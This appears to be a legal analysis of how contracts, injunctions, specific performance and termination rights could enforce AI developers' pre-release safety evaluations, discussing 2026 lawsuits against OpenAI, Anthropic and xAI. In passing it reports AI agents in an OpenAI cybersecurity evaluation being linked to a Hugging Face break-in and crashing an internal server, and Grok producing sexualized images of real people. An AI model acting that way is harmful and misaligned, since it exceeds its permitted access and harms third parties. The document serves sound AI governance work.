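A contract clause stating that money would not be a sufficient remedy is most useful in Delaware, where the court held in Martin Marietta Materials v. Vulcan Materials (2012) that such a clause is enough on its own to establish irreparable harm. Martin Marietta and Vulcan, the two largest American producers of crushed stone and gravel, had signed confidentiality agreements containing such clauses in 2010 so that they could discuss a merger. The talks failed, and in December 2011 Martin Marietta launched a hostile bid, using and disclosing what it had learned from Vulcan. After a trial, the Court of Chancery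 held in May 2012 that Martin Marietta had broken the agreements, and it barred the company from pursuing the bid for four months. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision within weeks, and Martin Marietta gave up the bid.

The four-month order worked partly because hostile takeovers are slow. Almost five months passed between the launch of the bid and the judgment, and the shareholders still had not decided anything. The court also issued it as a final order after a full trial, and the bank would not have time for a trial if a developer were about to publish weights.

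Even in Delaware, the clause does not fully bind the judge. In AM General Holdings v. Renco Group, decided later in 2012, the Court of Chancery said that it need not ignore facts that plainly show no irreparable harm. A plaintiff with such a clause must still prove that it will probably win and that the balance of hardships favors it.

Federal judges generally want independent proof of irreparable harm, even when the contract provides that a breach would cause it. Dominion Video, a Christian broadcaster, had such a clause in its contract with the satellite company EchoStar, and a trial judge granted an injunction. In 2004 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Denver, reversed because Dominion had not shown any harm that money could not repair. The federal appeals court in New York was a little more receptive in Ticor Title Insurance v. Cohen (1999), where it said that such a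 clause might count as an admission by the party that signed it.

The choice of court may matter more to the bank than the choice of law, because federal judges usually apply the federal test for a preliminary injunction even when state law governs the contract. The bank's lawyers would want the contract to send disputes to the Delaware Court of Chancery and to stop the developer from moving them to federal court. They would also want the clause to explain the harm by stating that weights cannot be recalled after publication and that the bank is paying for an evaluation before release, not for compensation after it. This would give a skeptical judge some basis for granting the injunction.

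### The bond

A plaintiff who wins a temporary order in federal court normally must provide security, usually a bond from an insurer. Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires security in an amount that the judge considers proper to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to have been wrong. The federal government is exempt.

The developer in the bank's case would ask for a bond of $300m, the cost to it of a six-week delay. For a two-week restraining order, it might ask for $100m. If an insurer charged 1% a year, the $300m bond would cost the bank up to $3m, to guard against an expected loss of $50,000. If the bank then lost at trial, it could owe the developer up to $300m, more than the $200m it is paying for two years of service. A bank acting only in its own interest would therefore not ask for the order.

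Judges have some discretion over the amount of the bond, and some set a nominal sum when the plaintiff's case is strong or the public would benefit. The bank can also negotiate a contract term in which the developer waives the bond or agrees to a ceiling. Judges do not have to follow such a term but often do. The term is probably worth more to the bank than a clause about irreparable harm, because a bank that cannot afford the bond gets no order even if it meets every part of the test.

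### What the order can forbid, and whom it can protect

Rule 65(d) requires an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what the defendant must do or not do, without referring to another document. A judge therefore cannot just order a developer to comply with its safety framework, or even with paragraph 9 of a contract. In 1967 the Supreme Court overturned an order telling a dockworkers' union to comply with an arbitrator's award, because the union could not tell from the order what it had to do. The instructions have to be clear because someone who disobeys an injunction can be fined or jailed for contempt.

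Music publishers sued Anthropic for training its Claude models on song lyrics. They asked for an order against using their lyrics to train future models, but did not ask Anthropic to withdraw or retrain existing ones. Judge Eumi Lee refused the order on March 25, 2025 (Farella Braun + Martel, *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*). The publishers had not said how many songs it would cover, their list kept growing, and Anthropic would have had no definite way to check whether it was complying. Lee also found no irreparable harm, because the damage to the publishers' reputation seemed to come from Claude's output rather than its training, and money could make up for any lost license fees.

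Concord v. Anthropic was about copyright, but the point about wording also applies to safety clauses. Some kinds of clause are much easier than others to turn into a clear court order.

| Clause | Order a judge could make | What the parties could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Do not release the model until the named evaluator has delivered its report | Whether a very thin report counts |
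| Notice | Do not release the model until 14 days after written notice | Very little |
| Access | Give the named evaluator access to the model by a fixed date | How much access is enough |
| Approval | Do not release the model without the committee's written consent | Whether the committee attached conditions |
| Halt | Do not release the model while it scores above a fixed figure on a named test | Who runs the test, and how |

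Only the access order requires the developer to act, and judges usually demand a stronger case before ordering action at this early stage. All five orders need a careful definition of "the model". If an order gives only a product name, the developer could train the same model for another day and release it under another name. The order should cover any version derived from the same training run.

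An injunction binds the developer, its staff, and anyone who knows about the order and works with the developer to get around it. It would probably bind a partner company preparing to host the weights on launch day, but it would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded them.

The developer might also argue that the order should protect only the bank. In Trump v. CASA (June 2025), a case about birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to block a government policy for everyone in the country. They may go only as far as needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. The developer could offer to withhold the untested model from the bank while releasing it to everyone else, and argue that this fully protects the bank.

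The argument should fail if the developer promised not to release the model to anyone. The Court accepted that complete relief for a plaintiff sometimes benefits other people too, as when a judge orders a noisy neighbor to turn down the music. The bank's share of the losses from an accident would come mostly from other people's use of the model, so an order covering only the bank's own account would give it almost no protection. But a clause that forbids the developer to supply an untested model "to the customer" would justify only the narrow order, so lawyers should word this part of a safety clause carefully.

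### England

English courts may be more willing to grant the promisee an order if the clause is worded as a promise not to do something. The rule comes from Doherty v Allman (1878), in which a landlord tried to stop a tenant from turning old storehouses into homes. The landlord lost because the lease contained no promise against it. But Lord Cairns said that when people knowingly agree not to do something, the court simply orders them not to do it, without asking how much harm a breach would cause or which side an order would hurt more.

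English courts decide most requests for a temporary order using a more general test, from American Cyanamid v Ethicon (1975). The claimant has to show only that there is a serious question to be tried, not that it will probably win. The judge then asks whether damages would be adequate for the claimant and, if not, which side would suffer more from a wrong decision. Where the temporary ruling will in practice decide the whole dispute, as it would with a release of open weights, judges examine the merits more closely.

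English judges sometimes also apply Lord Cairns's approach at this early stage, if the breach is clear. In Araci v Fallon (2011), the jockey Kieren Fallon had agreed to ride Native Khan and not to ride a rival horse against it, but planned to ride another horse in the Derby. A judge refused to stop him. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision hours before the race, holding that only special circumstances could justify refusing an injunction against a clear breach of such a promise. A court asked to stop a model launch would have about as little time.

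On this approach, "the developer will not release the model until the evaluator has reported" is a better clause than "the developer will have the model evaluated before release", although the two mean nearly the same thing. The bank's clause already takes the first form.

The promisee may also benefit from a cap on damages, which software suppliers usually include in their contracts. In AB v CD (2014), the Court of Appeal held that such a cap can make damages inadequate, because the claimant could not recover its full loss. But the claimant must normally give the English counterpart of the bond, an often unlimited promise to compensate the defendant if the order proves to have been wrong.

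### Publishing weights as speech

American courts presume that an order forbidding publication in advance, called a prior restraint, violates the First Amendment. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government argued that national security was at stake. A developer that wants to publish a model's weights could claim the same protection.

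Whether model weights count as speech is uncertain, and no court appears to have ruled on it. Several appeals courts have held that computer code can be speech, because programmers use it to communicate ideas. However, in Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), the federal appeals court in New York upheld an injunction against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. Weights seem further from speech than that program, since they are billions of numbers that nobody can read. But researchers publish weights so that others can study and modify them, which is a form of scientific communication.

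The bank would mainly reply that the developer gave up the right to publish early when it signed the contract. In Cohen v. Cowles Media (1991), two newspapers had named a source after promising him anonymity. The Supreme Court allowed him to claim damages, reasoning that the newspapers had imposed the restriction on themselves. However, Cohen sought money, not an order against publication. The Court had gone further in Snepp v. United States (1980), which upheld a former CIA officer's agreement to submit his writings for review, and Judge Lamberth relied on the same line of cases when he rejected John Bolton's free speech defense. But Snepp and Bolton had both handled government secrets, and a private customer's interest is weaker.

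Courts do not always enforce confidentiality agreements. In 2020 a New York judge refused to block a book by Mary Trump, Donald Trump's niece, despite a confidentiality clause in a 2001 family settlement. He thought enforcing the clause against a book of such public interest would be an improper prior restraint, and the publisher had already shipped many copies.

The bank's case is better than that one. The developer is a company with its own lawyers, it accepted the restriction in return for payment, and it promised only to wait for a report, after which it can publish whatever it likes. A sentence waiving the developer's free speech objections to an order would help, because judges look for a clear waiver. A government promisee would have more to prove, since judges weigh the public interest before they let a government enforce a waiver of constitutional rights.

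The objection is also weaker for a hosted model, because the order suspends a service rather than suppressing a publication. Developers may still argue that a chatbot's answers are speech, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at an early stage of a case against Character.AI.

DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner (2003) concerned the same DVD program, whose author had allegedly obtained a trade secret in breach of a software license. The California Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not forbid a preliminary injunction against posting the program. A lower court lifted the injunction the next year because the program was already widely available online.

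### Suits to halt AI development without a contract

Two pending cases ask judges for much broader orders than the bank would. Neither relies on a contract, as far as news reports show.

In June 2026, Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI under the state's consumer protection statute and the common law, alleging that the company had misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and created a public nuisance. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, and on July 10 the state asked for it to be sent back (Breckenridge, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). The case returned to state court only in September (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). The dispute over which court should hear the case took two months, longer than the bank's whole evaluation.

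On September 28, Florida asked for a temporary injunction, the state's name for a preliminary one. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. It would also stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. Florida argued that OpenAI's own leaders had called for outside limits: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." News outlets had reported no ruling by early December.

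The motion's evidence varies in strength. It cites incidents that OpenAI has acknowledged, such as the Hugging Face break-in, and a company's own statements are good evidence against it. It also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Gonzalez Rogers's treatment of the articles in Musk's case suggests that a judge might give that report little weight. OpenAI had also recently paused training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The judge may wonder what an order would add, although OpenAI alone decides when the pause ends.

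The order's wording could also be a problem, because Florida's procedural rules, like the federal ones, require an injunction to describe what it forbids. If the order only said "independent safety guardrails", OpenAI would have to guess which guardrails were good enough. The bank's testing clause avoids this by having the parties agree in advance on what must happen before release.

In the second case, filed on November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They rely on California's unfair competition law, arguing that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems. They also say they have had to divert resources from other work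 to deal with the threat. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

A win for Florida or the nonprofits would show that a judge is willing to interrupt AI development based on current evidence about its dangers. It would not show that a promisee could get a similar order, because judges often presume harm when a government enforces a statute that provides for injunctions, whereas a private plaintiff has to prove it. A loss would be even weaker evidence about contract claims, since a judge could refuse to halt an entire industry and still hold one developer to a promise about one model.

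The San Francisco court would also hear any dispute over OpenAI's memorandum with California. California judges weigh how likely the plaintiff is to win against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, rather than applying the four-part federal test. If the attorney general sued on the memorandum alone, he might not get the presumption that governments get under statutes, because his claim would rest on a contract. California law also forbids an injunction against breaking a contract if the court would not order its performance at the end of the case, so a temporary order would depend partly on whether specific performance is available.

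In a letter to California's governor dated October 15, 2026, Anthropic suggested a statutory process in which independent evaluators would report risks to the attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model that posed a near-term risk of catastrophic harm. The order could cover release, internal use or further development, according to *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic has been making a similar case in Washington with a draft federal bill. OpenAI's recommendations to the governor, sent five days later, supported shutdown controls and auditors inside the companies but not court orders of this kind.

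Such a law would remove some of the bank's biggest difficulties, because the attorney general would represent the people who bear nearly all the risk. But the attorney general would need evidence that the model was dangerous, and might have none if the developer had skipped the evaluation. The bank would have to prove only that nobody had done it.

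## Orders to carry out the promised safety work

A temporary order can delay a release, but it does not get the model evaluated. To get the evaluation, the bank would have to ask for specific performance at the end of the case. In California, its chances of winning specific performance also affect whether a judge will grant a temporary order.

### The tests for specific performance

Sections 357 to 367 of the Restatement deal with specific performance. Under section 360, a judge deciding whether money would be adequate considers how hard it is to prove the loss, whether the claimant could buy a substitute, and whether the defendant could pay. The bank's best argument is that it can't buy a substitute. It could easily afford $5m for its own evaluation, but no evaluator can test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it. Once a hosted model is public, the bank could hire the evaluator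 to test that version and claim the cost from the developer. Its lawyers would then have to explain what such a test would miss, such as how the model behaves with its safeguards switched off.

Under section 362, the promise's terms must also be certain enough for a judge to base an order on them. A promise too vague for that can still support a claim for damages.

Under section 366, a judge can refuse an order if enforcing or supervising it would take more effort than the benefit justifies. Section 364 also allows a refusal where the order would cause unfair hardship, and the developer would certainly cite its $300m as hardship. Under section 367, a court will not order anyone to perform personal services, so it could not make a particular researcher test the model, but it could still order the developer to commission the tests.

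In Delaware, a claimant seeking specific performance must prove its case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than is usual in civil cases, and must be ready to perform its own obligations. The state's supreme court confirmed this in Osborn v. Kemp (2010), a dispute over the sale of a house. The bank should therefore be careful about withholding its fees while it seeks an order.

Section 3390 of California's Civil Code bars specific performance of a promise to procure the act or consent of a third person. A developer could argue that this covers a promise to obtain an evaluator's report or an outside committee's approval. A promise not to release the model until the report exists should avoid the problem, because the developer can keep that promise without anyone's help.

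### Five promises compared

| Promise | What would prove compliance | Chance of an order |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver an evaluator's report | The report | Good |
| Give an auditor access | The auditor's confirmation | Good, if the contract lists what the auditor may see |
| Obtain a committee's approval before release | A signed approval | Good for a ban on release without approval; very poor for an order that the committee approve |
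| Use "reasonable efforts" on safety | Expert evidence on what a careful developer would do | Poor, unless the contract or the industry supplies a standard |
| Keep risk "acceptable" | Nothing that both sides are likely to accept | Very poor |

A judge needs little knowledge of AI to check whether a company has delivered a report, granted access or produced a signed approval. Access is the most likely of these to cause repeated disputes. In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, OpenAI let the newspaper's experts search its training data on dedicated machines. In November 2024 the newspaper's lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased some of the experts' work. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the newspaper's side had requested. An auditor testing an unreleased model could easily have a similar dispute, though a judge can usually settle it by ordering more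 time or another machine.

Courts sometimes order a company to make the efforts it promised. In Hexion v. Huntsman (2008), the chemical company Hexion had agreed to buy its rival Huntsman and to use "reasonable best efforts" to obtain the loans for the deal. It then tried to get out of the deal. The Delaware Court of Chancery ordered Hexion to keep its promises, except the promise to complete the purchase. Hexion made the efforts, but the banks refused to lend and the deal collapsed.

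The judge in Hexion's case had a good idea of what a willing buyer does to get a loan. There is much less agreement about what a careful AI developer does before a release. Published safety policies could supply part of a standard, but they differ from one another.

"Acceptable" risk is harder still, because experts who agree on the size of a risk may disagree about whether to take it. If the bank thinks a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100bn accident is too high and the developer does not, the contract contains no standard the judge can use to decide between them.

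### Twitter v. Musk

Twitter's suit to make Elon Musk complete his $44bn purchase shows how fast the Delaware Court of Chancery can handle a claim for specific performance. Musk's side asked for a trial much later than October 2022, but Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick refused to wait that long. "Delay threatens irreparable harm," she said, according to Fortune's *Twitter wins its bid for an expedited trial* (2022). Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Gets First Win Against Musk Over Deal Pullout* reported that she cited an earlier case that had reached trial within three months. She later set the trial to start on October 17.

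In early October, Musk agreed to go ahead with the purchase. Twitter objected to pausing the lawsuit because his agreement did not ensure that the sale would close quickly enough. McCormick (2022), in *Twitter, Inc. v. Elon R. Musk et al*, paused the case until 5 p.m. on October 28. If the sale had not closed by then, the lawyers were to email her that evening for trial dates in November. The sale closed on October 27, about 15 weeks after Twitter sued, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Narrows Enforceability of Con Ed Provision*.

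McCormick therefore never decided whether to order the purchase. The contract allowed Twitter to force a closing only if Musk's lenders were ready to provide their share of the money, so its right to the order was open to some dispute. Delaware Lawyer (2022), a magazine for the state's bar, suggested that even slight doubt about the remedy could have justified the hundreds of millions of dollars both sides spent on lawyers. The court had ordered reluctant buyers to complete acquisitions before, including the meat company Tyson Foods in 2001, but Delaware Lawyer noted that the state's supreme court had never affirmed such an order.

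The case is good evidence about speed, but an order to buy a company is easier to supervise than an order to do most safety work. Once the buyer pays and the deal closes, nobody has to judge how well the buyer performed. Among safety clauses, a promise to deliver a named evaluator's report is the most similar to a promise to buy a company.

If a temporary order delays the release until the trial, the developer could finish the evaluation long before then and would have little reason to keep litigating. If the developer has already published the weights, a final order can still require evaluations of later models during the rest of the two-year contract.

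### The Argyll supermarket and constant supervision

The leading English case concerns a supermarket in Sheffield. Argyll Stores had promised its landlord, the Co-operative Insurance Society, to keep the shop open during normal hours under a lease that ran until 2014. The shop lost about £70,000 in a year, and Argyll closed it in May 1995. The landlord asked the court to order Argyll to reopen it. The trial judge refused, noting among other things that refitting the shop would cost more than £1m, but the Court of Appeal made the order. In 1997 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, overturned the order.

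In *Co-operative Insurance Society Ltd v Argyll Stores (Holdings) Ltd* (Estates Gazette), Lord Hoffmann explained why judges object to orders that need constant supervision. They worry that the parties would keep returning for rulings on whether the tenant was doing enough, not that a court official would have to stand in the shop. The judge could enforce those rulings only by punishing the tenant for contempt, and Lord Hoffmann wrote that making commercial decisions under that threat was "no way to run a business".

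He was less worried about orders to achieve a result, because a judge can look at finished building work once, or rely on a certificate, and decide whether it complies. An evaluator's report is a result, but monitoring a hosted model for misuse over two years is an activity, like keeping a shop open. The bank could make the monitoring obligation easier to enforce by requiring a monthly report from an outside monitor, although an order for the reports would not guarantee good monitoring.

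Hoffmann also expected that a tenant forced to stay open would cut its costs as far as the order allowed. Similarly, a developer forced to commission an evaluation might choose the cheapest evaluator and ask for the shortest report.

His point about bargaining power is a particular problem for the bank. When an order would cost the defendant far more than the breach costs the claimant, the claimant can demand a large payment to give up the order. Here the order would cost the developer $300m and the breach costs the bank only $50,000, so both companies would be better off if the bank accepted $100m to drop the case. People outside the contract would lose their protection and get none of the money. A charity or a public authority would be less likely to sell its rights, though it might still give way under pressure.

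Other shops in the center also suffered when the supermarket closed, but Hoffmann gave that little weight because Argyll had promised them nothing. American judges may be more willing to consider outsiders' interests. In Laclede Gas v. Amoco Oil (1975), a federal appeals court ruled that Amoco should be ordered to keep supplying propane under a long-term contract, partly because the public had an interest in the supply. The court also thought the order would need little supervision.

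### Special masters and monitors

A judge can also delegate much of the supervision. In City Stores v. Ammerman (1967), the developers of the Tysons Corner shopping center had promised a department-store company a lease, then refused to grant it. A federal judge ordered them to grant the lease even though the two sides had not settled the building's design. If they could not agree, the judge would appoint a special master, an outside expert or lawyer who handles part of a case for the court. Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows such appointments for work after trial that a judge could not do effectively or in time, and lets the judge decide who pays the master.

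Microsoft's antitrust settlement with the US government, which a judge approved in 2002, is probably the best template for AI safety orders. It set up a committee of three software experts to monitor compliance. The experts could inspect Microsoft's source code under confidentiality rules, and Microsoft paid for their work. A similar committee could examine an unreleased AI model without exposing the developer's secrets to the other party to the contract.

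However, Microsoft had agreed to that arrangement. In 1998, a federal appeals court had stopped a judge from referring an earlier dispute to a special master, the law professor Lawrence Lessig, over Microsoft's objection. The court held that the judge had to decide what Microsoft's obligations meant. A master could therefore check whether an auditor received 200 hours of access, or whether a report covers every test on a list. If the contract says only that risk must be "acceptable", the judge would have to decide what the developer promised before a master could check compliance.

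### Enforcing the approval right at OpenAI

If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee voted against a release and the company scheduled the launch anyway, the nonprofit could sue under the unpublished contract that the California memorandum requires. A judge could forbid the company to release the model without the committee's written approval. The nonprofit would need the contract, a record of the vote and evidence of the launch plan.

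The extensive overlap between the two boards may make it harder to find someone willing to bring the case. The committee is part of the nonprofit's board, so it probably could not sue in its own name. If the nonprofit's directors were willing to act, they might not need a court, because paragraph 2 of the memorandum confirms the nonprofit board's power to remove the company's directors.

The Attorney General could not sue the company on the memorandum alone, because the company is not a party to it. He could ask a court to order the nonprofit to sign the approval contract, if it has not done so, or to send him a copy. A judge could quickly check compliance with either order. The nonprofit might still cite section 3390, since the company also has to sign, but that objection looks weak when the nonprofit controls the company.

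He could also try to stop the nonprofit from giving up its approval right. Paragraph 9 allows amendments to the contract and requires OpenAI to send him any material amendment promptly. An amendment that left the committee with only an advisory role would plainly conflict with the promise of an "effective approval right".

Making the nonprofit use the right would be much harder. The memorandum does not require it to sue the company, and judges are reluctant to take that kind of decision away from a board. The Attorney General could argue that an approval right is not "effective" if the company can ignore it without consequences. That is a reasonable reading, but he would still have to persuade the judge to order the nonprofit to sue the company.

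Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, would face similar difficulties. The Delaware Department of Justice says she will receive advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. But her office's document is a "Statement of No Objection", which sounds less like a contract than California's memorandum does.

Claims about anything other than a release would be harder to prove. The right covers company actions "relating to safety and security", and according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets those words. In the case of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI's staff connected suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation on June 27, 2026, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the AI agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. Outsiders do not know whether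 the committee heard about any of this, or whether the restart needed its approval.

Because the approval right follows OpenAI's practice before the restructuring, the Attorney General would also need evidence of what the committee did before October 2025, such as its minutes and the private board document on its powers. The chair's testimony about delayed releases would help if those delays happened before that date. If the committee had reviewed only releases, OpenAI would argue that it never needed approval for internal tests.

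### Contempt and daily penalties

If a developer disobeys an order, an American court can hold it in contempt. In civil contempt, a judge can fine the developer for each day of disobedience, jail the people responsible until they comply, or make the developer compensate the claimant. Criminal contempt punishes a past violation, and the defendant has many of the protections of a criminal trial.

Daily fines work well against a developer that refuses to hire an evaluator or to switch off a hosted model, because the developer can end the fines by obeying. They are much less useful once the developer has published the model's weights, because it can no longer undo the violation. A Virginia judge fined a union more than $64m for violating an injunction during a strike. In United Mine Workers v. Bagwell (1994), the Supreme Court overturned $52m of those fines, holding that they were criminal punishment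 and that the union was entitled to a jury.

Vague wording also protects a defendant at this stage. The Supreme Court held in Taggart v. Lorenzen (2019) that civil contempt is inappropriate where there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether an order covered the conduct. A developer ordered to use reasonable efforts could nearly always find such a doubt. Enforcement can be slow even when the order is clearer. Epic Games complained in March 2024 that Apple was evading an injunction on App Store payments, and the judge held Apple in contempt more than a year later.

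In some civil-law countries, judges can set a daily penalty for noncompliance in the original order. A Dutch court did this in a case about Grok, xAI's chatbot. Users had used it to make huge numbers of sexualized images of real people, and Offlimits, a Dutch nonprofit that fights online abuse, sued xAI and two companies that run the social network X. The claim relied on data protection law and tort, not on a contract, but Dutch judges can attach the same kind of penalty to an order to perform a contract.

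In its *Interim Judgement* (2026), the Amsterdam District Court prohibited xAI from generating images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and from producing child sexual abuse material there. It also ordered xAI to explain in writing how it had complied. Each of the three companies faced a penalty of €100,000 a day, payable to Offlimits and capped at €10m. The court ruled on March 26, five weeks after Offlimits applied.

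The defendants said they had already fixed the problem. But on March 9, the day their lawyers categorically denied that Grok could still make such images, Offlimits used it to make a video of a real man undressing. The defendants also argued that it was technically impossible to guarantee complete compliance. The judge still imposed the penalties, noting that the defendants would pay nothing if their safeguards worked as well as they said.

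The judge's order banned a result that anyone with an account could test for, and left the engineering, including the choice of filters, to xAI. A common-law judge might hesitate to leave the method open when a mistake could lead to a finding of contempt. A fixed daily penalty is less drastic, so a Dutch judge can more comfortably let the defendant choose how to comply.

Hoffmann's objections may soon come up in another Grok case. In *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Labour politician Jess Asato wants an English judge to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into the chatbot. Her claim does not rest on a contract either. An order to maintain safeguards indefinitely would resemble the order to keep the supermarket open, while compliance with a ban on sexualized images of Asato would be easier to check.

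The Dutch penalties would not deter the developer in the bank's case. At €100,000 a day, or about $115,000 according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026), the developer would owe less than $5m over the six weeks of the evaluation, while skipping the evaluation would earn it an extra $300m. A penalty would have to exceed about $7m a day to make waiting the cheaper choice, and even that would not be enough if the total were capped too low.

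### Drafting a clause that a court can enforce

The bank could improve its chances by turning its testing clause into something like this:

> The developer will not release a Covered Model until the Evaluator has delivered to both parties a signed report covering every test in Schedule 1. The developer will give the Evaluator the access listed in Schedule 2 for at least 30 working days. Either party may ask a court to order performance of this clause.

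A judge could copy most of this wording into an order. The ban on release avoids the California rule about third persons, and the judge can check for the evaluator's signature. The schedules should state whether the evaluator gets the model with its safeguards removed, and how much computing power and staff help the evaluator receives. Otherwise a developer could technically comply while making serious testing impossible.

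If the contract also fixes a sum payable on breach, it should state that paying the sum does not entitle the developer to release the model. Under section 361 of the Restatement, such a sum does not by itself prevent specific performance, but the developer could still argue that the parties meant to let it choose between performing and paying.

The same approach can work for some vaguer promises. "Reasonable efforts" could mean at least a listed set of tests and a minimum budget, while the general duty would still cover anything not listed. "Acceptable" risk could mean a score below a stated figure on a named test.

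A fixed list of tests goes out of date quickly, however, and a test that is informative when the parties sign may reveal little about a model released a year later. The contract could let the evaluator update the tests and certify that the new ones are at least as demanding. That gives the evaluator a lot of power, so the bank should not let the developer choose or replace the evaluator alone. The contract should also name a substitute in case the evaluator turns down the job, because otherwise the developer could claim that performance is impossible.

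## Termination, suspension and withheld funding

A promisee can also respond to a breach without going to court, by ending the contract, suspending its own performance until the developer complies, or withholding further funding. It doesn't have to prove irreparable harm or post a bond to do so. But it can withhold only what it supplies, which for most promisees is money.

### From breach to termination

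A promisee can stop performing only if the breach is material. Under section 241 of the Restatement, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Breach*, judges consider the lost benefit, whether money would adequately compensate for it, the chance of a cure, how much the party in breach would forfeit and whether it acted in good faith. Suppose the developer has released its model without the evaluation it promised the bank. The bank's case is weakest on the lost benefit, because it is paying $200m mainly to use the models, which still work, and the developer will call the $5m evaluation a side promise.

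The other factors mostly favor the bank. Damages would compensate it poorly, because nobody knows what the evaluation would have found. The developer would forfeit little, since it has already collected fees for the months it has served. It broke its promise deliberately and for profit, which counts as bad faith. If it has published the weights, it also cannot cure the breach. A judge would probably find the breach material, but the bank would be safer with a contract that defines it as material.

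Smaller departures from the contract are less likely to count as material breaches. In one of the Restatement's examples, a builder's subcontractor mistakenly installs pipe from the wrong factory, identical to the right pipe except for the name stamped on it. The breach is not material, and the owner still has to pay. A developer that used a different but equally good evaluator could argue that its breach was not material either.

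Even a material breach does not usually end the contract at once. Under section 242, it first suspends the promisee's duties, and it ends them only when the breaching party has run out of time to cure. In one example, a customer makes a progress payment two days late and adds compensation for the delay. The builder refuses the money and cancels, which makes the builder liable for ending the contract.

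Commercial contracts often replace this loose standard with a fixed period, such as 30 days from written notice. That period suits the bank badly because the evaluation takes six weeks. A developer that starts it on the day the notice arrives will still miss the deadline, and it can keep the untested model on the market for all 30 days. A better clause would require the developer to withdraw a hosted model within a day and then give it time to finish the evaluation. The contract should allow no cure period for published weights.

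If the developer does not cure the breach, the bank must choose between ending the contract and suspending its own performance. Ending the contract releases both sides from their remaining duties, including the developer's promise to have its next models evaluated. The bank can still claim damages, but it gains no power to forbid a release, and it loses the promise on which it could have based an injunction against a later release. The parties can keep that promise in force by agreeing that the safety clause survives termination.

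If the bank suspends payment, the developer still owes the evaluation. But the bank probably can't keep using the models for free. Section 240 treats matching portions of a contract, such as a month of access and a month's fee, almost as separate bargains, so the bank would owe the fee for any month in which it used the models. A bank that has built its customer service around a model may suffer more from suspension than the developer does.

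The bank should also reserve its rights in writing, because a promisee that knows of a breach and carries on as normal can lose the right to end the contract over it. Under English law, the bank would need an express right to suspend because there is no general one.

### Conditions and promises

A condition is an event that has to happen before a party must perform. In the Restatement's example, a cargo owner agrees to pay for shipping on condition that the ship sails directly to Portsmouth. If the ship stops at another port on the way, the cargo owner owes nothing, but can't sue for breach unless the contract also makes direct sailing a promise.

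Nobody has to decide whether a failure to meet a condition was material. If a charter makes it a condition that the ship be ready in New York by March 1, and the ship arrives on March 2, the charterer can cancel the charter. But a seller of land who only promised to deliver the deed by February 1 can usually deliver it a day late and still hold the buyer to the sale, even if a printed form says that "time is of the essence."

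The cargo owner is also protected if it refused to pay before it knew about the stop. This rule is useful for AI safety obligations because outsiders rarely know what has happened inside a developer. A lender that withholds money on a suspicion has done nothing wrong if the developer did skip the evaluation, but the lender is in breach if the suspicion was mistaken.

A lender could agree to advance $1bn in four parts, each only if the evaluator certifies that it has reported on every model the developer has released. If the certificate doesn't arrive, the lender keeps its money, and the developer has to sue to get it. An investor that pays in stages can also withhold money if a condition isn't met. In 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed to invest up to $40bn in OpenAI, but could cut the total to $20bn if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year, a condition unrelated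 to safety. OpenAI finished restructuring in October.

A condition has to be clearly worded, because judges who are unsure tend to read a term as a promise. English lawyers use the word "condition" for a promise so important that any breach allows the other side to end the contract, so an English contract should spell out what happens if the event does not occur. Judges can also excuse a condition that would cause one side a disproportionate loss. A lender that pays even though a condition has not been met may waive it. If an investor pressed for an early launch that left the developer no time for the evaluation, the investor probably could not refuse to pay because the evaluation was not done.

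### What each promisee can withhold

| Promisee | What it can withhold | Direct effect on a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Fees and its own use of the model | None for other users |
| Investor | Payments it has not yet made | None |
| Lender | Further loans; it may also demand early repayment | None |
| Supplier of computing power | Servers | Goes offline unless the developer can run it elsewhere |

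The bank has too little leverage as a customer to deter the developer from skipping the evaluation. If the bank left on the first day, the developer would lose at most $200m in fees, less than the $300m that skipping the evaluation earns. With a year left on the contract, the loss would be $100m, so three such banks would have to leave together to cancel out the gain.

A termination right is stronger if the party that terminates also gets paid. In April 2026 the coding company Cursor gave SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI business, an option to buy Cursor. If SpaceX materially breaches the option agreement and does not cure the breach, Cursor can terminate and collect $10bn in fees, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), a filing for its stock market listing.

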